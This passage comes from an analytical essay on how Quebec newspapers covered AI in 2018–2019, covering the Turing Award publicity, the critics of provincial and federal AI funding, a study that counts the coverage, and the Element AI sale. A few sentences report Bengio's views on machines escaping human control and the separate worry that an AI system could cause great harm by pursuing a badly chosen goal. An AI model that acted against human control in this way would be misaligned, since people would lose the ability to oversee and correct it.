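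The releases show what information was available to French-language reporters on 27 March, but not what they printed. Bengio's press list doesn't show this either, because it has no entries between 11 March and 4 April 2019.

CIFAR treated the laureates almost equally, with a paragraph on the posts each man held. Mila naturally concentrated on Bengio, and all three technical contributions in its release are his. A Montreal reporter who relied on Mila's release would have learned very little about why the other two deserved a share of the award. English-language trade coverage had its own national bias. Design Engineering's *Canadian AI pioneers win ‘Nobel Prize’ of tech* credited Bengio and Hinton with paving the way for AI hubs in Montreal and Toronto, and mentioned LeCun, who worked in New York, almost as an afterthought.

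Explanations of deep learning became looser the further they were from the universities. Mila's release said that artificial neurons "only loosely resemble" those in the brain, and described how a learning algorithm changes the connections until pixels lead to the label "cat". Farrow said that the method took *a little* inspiration from the brain. Design Engineering wrote that machines could now "learn like humans" and called this breakthrough artificial intelligence, as though deep learning were the whole field. Some newsrooms took more care, and one employee told Dandurand and colleagues that he had ordered a diagram of a neural network around the time of the award because readers were now ready for one. He dated the award to late 2018, an easy mistake because the 2018 prize was announced in 2019.

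The releases also differed on which funders deserved credit. CIFAR's president, Alan Bernstein, said that the prize showed the power of sustained investment in basic research, and Farrow traced the three men's collaboration to a CIFAR programme that Hinton had founded in 2004. The New York Times' *Three Pioneers in Artificial Intelligence Win Turing Award* (2019) also credited the Canadian government with backing Hinton's research community. Bernstein's claim served CIFAR's interests, but the chronology supports it. Bengio's slides for the National Assembly date his fundamental breakthroughs to 2000–2011 and the main applications to 2012–2014.

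The award could not show that the newer public money had been well spent, because the prizewinning work predated IVADO's federal grant in 2016, the federal AI strategy in 2017 and the supercluster in 2018. If anything, it supported a different kind of spending, since it honoured years of patient work in an unfashionable field. Two months earlier, by contrast, Boivin had described the new Mila almost entirely in terms of what it would do for companies.

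French-language outlets also honoured Bengio. Radio-Canada had named him its scientist of the year for 2017. La Presse made him its personality of the week in June 2019, according to a notice from Mila, and its personality of the year in science at the start of 2020. His achievements justified these honours, and news organisations commonly give such titles, but they make it more awkward for the outlets to question him about grants, companies and job forecasts.

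### "Killer robots" and the Terminator

The award releases from CIFAR, McGill and Mila did not mention any danger from AI, but the laureates did when reporters interviewed them. Another iNFOnews report, written in Montreal the week of the award, opened with Bengio and Hinton warning about weapons that choose and kill people without a human decision. Hinton said the technology already existed and desperately needed regulation. Bengio worried that someone could combine drones with facial recognition: "You could basically select a particular list of people and have them killed."

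Both wanted an international treaty, and the obvious objection was that the countries most likely to build such weapons wouldn't sign. Bengio answered by citing the 1997 ban on land mines. The United States, China and Russia had all stayed out, he said, yet American companies gradually stopped making mines because of the stigma. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the software that recognises a face for a drone can be much the same as the software that unlocks a phone, which makes it harder to stigmatise than a land mine, which has few uses besides maiming people. Bengio admitted that progress at the United Nations was slow because a few countries could hold everything up. According to Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, governments were discussing such weapons there when the award was announced, and all three laureates had signed public letters calling for action.

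The warning reached its widest audience through The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (2019), a profile published on 29 March. It led with Bengio's fear of a dark future, but gave far more space to his childhood, his career and his dislike of scientific celebrity. The "now" in the headline was misleading, and Quebecers who followed the subject in French had little reason to think that he had just begun to worry. La Presse and Radio-Canada had both run items on killer robots in the autumn of 2017, and in January 2018 Radio-Canada ran an item on the benefits and dangers of AI with Bengio's name in the title.

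He also worried about misuse beyond the battlefield. In an interview with *Nature*, which Common Dreams (2019) reported in early April, he said the dangers of abuse were "very real" and that people had to "raise flags before bad things happen".

But he did not yet take seriously the idea of machines escaping human control. He told The New York Times that the "Terminator scenario", in which a machine turns on its maker, was "ridiculous" because machines have no egos or wish for freedom, and that people were projecting their own psychology onto them. This is a good answer to the film, but it doesn't address a worry some AI researchers already had, that a system with no feelings could do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal very effectively.

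Bengio later changed his mind about how dangerous his field was. University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* quotes him calling it "a tough pill to swallow" to realise that one has spent years promoting a potentially harmful technology. The article also says that it took ten years to sound the alarm, which, taken literally, is unfair to Bengio, who was campaigning against autonomous weapons in 2017. The claim makes more sense if the alarm was about losing control of AI, a danger that none of the Quebec headlines on his press list for 2018 and 2019 mentions.

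## Critics, studies of the coverage and what happened afterwards

### Critics of the funding

On 26 March 2019, the day before the Turing Award announcement, the progressive Montreal think tank IRIS published a study of what Quebec could expect from its spending on AI. In *Financer l'intelligence artificielle, quelles retombées économiques et sociales pour le Québec ?*, Lomazzi, Lavoie-Moore and Gélinas (2019) questioned the strategy the province had followed since 2017. They found gaps in the documents on AI's economic potential for Quebec and wrote that public policy did not seem directly aligned with the collective interest.

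The institute opened its press release by saying that Ottawa and Quebec had put more than $2 billion into AI since 2016, before counting tax credits, with no guarantee of economic returns. The lack of a guarantee is a weak objection, since research spending never comes with one. The total is harder to judge. Governments had spread much of the money over five to seven years, so by March 2019 they had promised a good deal of it but not yet paid it. In 2022 another critic, Mahdi Khelfaoui of the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières, put federal and provincial spending since 2017 at nearly $1.2 billion, although three more years had passed. The two critics must have counted different things. Much of the gap would disappear if one of them included all five superclusters ($950 million) and the other only Scale AI (about $230 million).

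Le Devoir published an article by Karl Rettino-Parazelli the same day, under a headline about public investment in AI without guaranteed returns. The headline closely matches the title of the press release, which IRIS had sent out at 5:30 that morning. Criticism of the sector therefore seems to have reached the paper in the same way as the sector's own announcements. Rettino-Parazelli had also written an article in January 2018 with a headline about self-driving cars creating 35,000 jobs in Canada by 2021, though reporters often don't write their own headlines.

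Yves Gingras, a historian and sociologist of science at the Université du Québec à Montréal, also criticised the press. One journalist interviewed by Dandurand and colleagues summed up Gingras's message as saying that everyone, including the media, had been naive and got taken in. This journalist tried to take a position between Gingras and the people who said that AI would revolutionise the world. When the researchers pressed him, he agreed that reporters could have been more critical of what people were telling them. A middle position is natural for a reporter, but it doesn't help to establish whether Quebec factories were actually using AI, which a reporter could check.

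### Counting the coverage

The main study of the coverage, by Dandurand and colleagues, uses 7,244 articles from 2012 to 2021. La Presse supplied 2,295 and Le Devoir 1,152. The rest came from the Globe and Mail (2,788), the Toronto Star (954) and the magazine Maclean's (55). The researchers had wanted 13 outlets but couldn't afford the data. The Journal de Montréal, Radio-Canada and Les Affaires are missing, so the counts don't show whether a tabloid, a public broadcaster or a business paper treated AI differently.

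The researchers used three methods. In topic modelling, a program groups articles with similar vocabulary, and researchers then read the groups and name them. In named-entity recognition, a program picks out the names of people and organisations so that a computer can count them. The researchers also interviewed 14 journalists by video for one to two hours each, working from the same 19 questions. Seven of the 14 worked in French, nine lived in Quebec and only one was a woman.

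The researchers first tried three standard topic-modelling methods, which gave lopsided or apparently meaningless topics. They then switched to a fourth, which produced 39 topics in French and 55 in English. Choosing a method this way is common practice, but it means that the choice depended partly on their own idea of a sensible topic.

Coverage rose from just before 2017 and levelled off in 2020, so 2018 and 2019 fell in the busiest period. The study charts the number of articles but gives no exact yearly totals. Most interviewees dated the start of the hype to 2014 or 2015, well before the number of articles rose. They may have been remembering what companies were telling them rather than what they published.

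The share of French-language articles that ran in business pages is the figure that needs the most care. It is a third in the detailed count but nearly 45 percent in the summary by Dandurand and colleagues. The 129 French-language articles missing from the detailed count can't explain the gap, because even if all of them had run in business pages, the share would be only 36 percent.

The lower figure has problems too. The search term "IA", French for AI, also matched articles about iA, a large Quebec insurer, and video game reviews, because players call computer-controlled characters "AI". The researchers noticed both problems and kept the articles. The insurer articles probably raise the business share, since newspapers usually put insurers in their business pages, and the game reviews may lower it, but nobody has measured either effect.

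The section an article runs in is also an imprecise guide to its point of view. Le Devoir filed Rettino-Parazelli's 26 March piece on doubtful public spending under Économie, so it counts as business coverage, just as a report on a start-up's new investors would.

Dandurand and colleagues also conclude that the funding of AI research received little attention, yet they list public and private investment among the most frequent topics. Both can be true if newspapers reported the grants but seldom asked who had decided on them. The reporting on the superclusters in February 2018 fits this pattern. They note that several articles, including the two by Bellavance in La Presse, carried the same quotation from Navdeep Bains comparing the programme to Silicon Valley.

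One interviewee said Scale AI made so little news because its work with companies in supply chains was "nebulous" and reporters were more interested in the firm receiving the money than in the organization providing it. None of the 14 interviewees raised the close ties between universities, industry and government as a democratic problem. This finding is more convincing than the share of coverage classed as business news, because it doesn't depend on how a newspaper labels its pages.

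### Bengio, Gingras and the Terminator

Across the French and English coverage combined, Bengio's name appears 491 times in 344 articles and Geoffrey Hinton's 190 times in 117. Yann LeCun's appears in only 15 articles. Dandurand and colleagues report that Bengio was more prominent in the French-language papers and Hinton in the English-language ones, as one would expect from where they worked.

Bengio is therefore mentioned in about 5 percent of the corpus. Dandurand and colleagues also cite earlier research by Roberge, Morin and Senneville, who found him in 93 percent of all La Presse articles on AI. The newer corpus has 2,295 La Presse articles, and 93 percent of those would be more than 2,100, six times the number that mention him in all five publications combined. The earlier researchers must have used a much smaller or very differently chosen set of articles. Jonathan Roberge worked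 on both studies, so it is odd that the newer one doesn't explain the difference where it gives the figure.

Gingras appears eight times, in seven articles, and the Terminator 79 times. This comparison is a little unfair to the newspapers, because the corpus includes film and arts coverage and more than half of it is in English, where a Quebec sociologist is less likely to appear. Comparing Gingras with Bengio is more useful, since 49 articles mention Bengio for every one that mentions Gingras. The only critic to appear regularly was Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, but he was a British physicist who died in March 2018 and was in no position to assess Quebec's grants.

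Social scientists wrote this study, and one of their main complaints is that newspapers neglect social scientists. They also draw on research that Gingras co-wrote, including its description of Canada's AI network as "tricoté serré" (tightly knit). Their complaint may well be right, but they have a stake in it, much as Bengio has a stake in the reputation of deep learning. They planned a database of Canadian social scientists who work on AI, which would save reporters time and direct them to the researchers' colleagues.

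### Did ethics crowd out the law?

Dandurand and colleagues are more critical of the Montreal Declaration than most of the press was. They argue that because nobody advocates irresponsible AI, a company commits to very little by agreeing to be responsible, and that vague, voluntary principles took up attention that binding rules needed. The organisers consulted people for two years but left out the social scientists most critical of the project, and newspapers focused on how the text came about and what it might achieve. Dandurand and colleagues think the Declaration gave universities, companies and governments a shared language that left only the question of how to deploy AI responsibly.

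Some of the coverage they cite doesn't fit this account. In a 2018 interview with La Presse, the ethicist who coordinated the Declaration's scientific committee warned about the power of technology multinationals, their hold on online communication and the loss of jobs, so talking about ethics did not keep him from discussing power. Le Devoir was also running Pierre Trudel's columns calling for legal regulation. One freelancer thought the press had covered ethics very well, and perhaps too much.

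The study's summary states that ethics "dominates" public discussion of AI, but only ten of the topics concern ethics and social debates. It would be more accurate to say that ethics dominated the criticism of AI. The study also lists only nine of the Declaration's ten principles. It omits sustainable development, which is unfortunate because it later criticizes the public story about AI for ignoring how much energy AI uses.

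Their evidence that newspapers reported the ethical debate includes an article by Etienne Plamondon Emond, published on 22 September 2018, that probably appeared in a special supplement. A study of how newsrooms covered AI needs to separate supplement articles from the newsroom's own work.

### What the reporters said about their work

The journalists gave a more ordinary explanation for weak coverage. A French-speaking freelancer said that he wrote what he wanted and never discussed his articles before sending them in. A newspaper employee said that he felt free to turn down an angle his boss suggested. But a reporter with more than 20 years' experience said that colleagues ended up thinking alike about what counted as news, which could make coverage uniform without anyone giving orders.

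Money and time mattered more. One freelancer noted that the researchers interviewing him had a team and many months. For a column of about 1,000 words on the same subject, he would have two days and earn $200, roughly the minimum wage for two days' work. When an article is due the next day, he said, reporters call someone they already know who will pick up the phone. He admitted that they also call people whose answers they can predict. They might contact an ethicist for an article on ethics, but not for one on a new app.

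Dandurand and colleagues describe computer scientists as spokespeople who step into public debate to settle controversies in their own favour. In the freelancer's account, no such strategy was needed, because Bengio knew the subject and explained it well. Another freelancer said that even a reporter who was very good at mathematics would find it hard to stay critical in front of him. Both explanations fit the same coverage, but they call for different remedies. The researchers advise newsrooms to invest in technology journalism, follow the money and use more varied sources, though a freelancer paid $100 a day can't do much about the first two.

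Deadlines are only part of the explanation. An experienced technology reporter said that his editor once assigned him and two other journalists to find industrial uses of AI in Quebec. They found partnerships and projects but only trivial applications, and realised that companies had been misleading them for two years. One small firm told him that its deep learning system was about to take over the whole production line at the push of a button, but the system wasn't ready when he visited.

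The reporter wrote the story and put it aside. When he called the firm again in 2021, the system still wasn't running. The newsroom decided to start asking for concrete examples and stop glorifying the technology, but it didn't tell its readers what it had found. The article finally came out after his interview with the researchers, with the failures in its last section. This is the most damaging evidence in the study because the reporters had time to investigate, did it well, and still didn't think the result was news.

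Blottière's thesis isn't independent confirmation of any of this, since it uses the same interviews and Roberge supervised it. Blottière puts more weight on change over time, writing that the lack of concrete results soon turned attention to failures and that the controversies that followed made the sector adjust. Dandurand and colleagues think the more critical reporting had little effect on the belief that AI was inevitable and good for the economy.

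In the thesis, Blottiere also recommends investigative reporting on who pays for AI and who benefits. She opens by quoting a 2019 special issue of Le Devoir on the "fourth industrial revolution" and blames a journalistic shortcut for its exaggerated promises. This is a poor example, because the newsroom had no part in that year's advertiser-supported series on the subject.

### Element AI and the missing results

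Element AI had been the best advertisement for Montreal's boom. The Caisse de dépôt invested in it in 2019. On 30 November 2020 the American software company ServiceNow announced that it was buying the firm, and the Globe and Mail reported layoffs within hours. Three weeks later the same paper reported in a headline that the price was "$230-million" and that the founders' stake had lost most of its value.

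Dandurand and colleagues describe coverage that was uniformly favourable until the sale and only modestly more critical afterwards. One journalist told them that several reporters had known all along that the company had no working product, despite its public claims. If so, they withheld a newsworthy story from their readers. But he said this in 2021, with the benefit of hindsight. The coverage before the sale may also have been less uniform than the study suggests, since a Globe and Mail headline called the company's plan a "high-stakes gamble" in July 2019.

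The supercluster lasted longer but was hard to assess. In late 2020 the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who examines federal spending for Parliament, reported that the government had apparently set no measurable indicators for the superclusters' effect on companies' productivity or on new products. He couldn't say whether the programme was speeding up innovation or ever would. Khelfaoui cited the report in an opinion article attacking the government's claim to have a strategy, though the budget officer had not found that the programme had failed.

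That October, Globe and Mail columnist Konrad Yakabuski argued that $1 billion would never transform a $2-trillion economy. To meet the government's forecast of $50 billion in growth over ten years, each federal dollar would have to produce about $53, or $26 if private partners' matching money is counted. In 2021, the business publication The Logic called Scale AI by far the slowest of the five superclusters.

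In 2022 La Presse reported that only 6 percent of Quebec companies were using AI. Its columnist Jean-Philippe Décarie called for wider adoption, arguing that companies were neglecting expertise available in their own province. Dandurand and colleagues took the same figure as a sign that deep learning is hard to put to use. Both could be right, and the percentage alone isn't enough to choose between the two explanations. It gives a corner shop the same weight as a large manufacturer, so the share of workers in firms that used AI may have been quite different. It also predates the widespread use of chatbots in offices, so it is no guide to adoption in 2026.

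Décarie had interviewed Marie-Paule Jeansonne, the head of Forum IA Québec, which the provincial government had created in 2020 to promote AI. A few weeks later, a study commissioned by the forum ranked Quebec among the world's leaders. Jeansonne said it confirmed that the province had built a solid, world-class ecosystem. This was the sector's answer to doubts about the money. Khelfaoui objected that the reasoning was circular, because part of Quebec's high mark for government strategy came from the amount that governments had spent.

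The press of 2018 and 2019 often conflated two forecasts that have since fared differently. One was that AI would become very powerful. In December 2022 Blottiere still described AI with general, human-like abilities as a very uncertain prospect at best and a science-fiction myth at worst. Dandurand and colleagues dismissed a prediction, in a 2021 Globe and Mail opinion article, that AI would soon power nearly every human interaction with technology. They were right that the article gave no evidence, but AI has since improved so much that the prediction now looks closer to the truth than their dismissal.

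The other forecast was that this particular spending would bring Quebec jobs and growth, and AI's later progress does little to support it. A Quebec company that subscribes to an American chatbot counts as a user of AI, but it may not have benefited from Scale AI or Mila. To show that the supercluster created jobs or growth, someone would have to compare the companies it funded with similar ones it didn't. In 2020, the budget officer found no evidence that Ottawa had decided what to measure.
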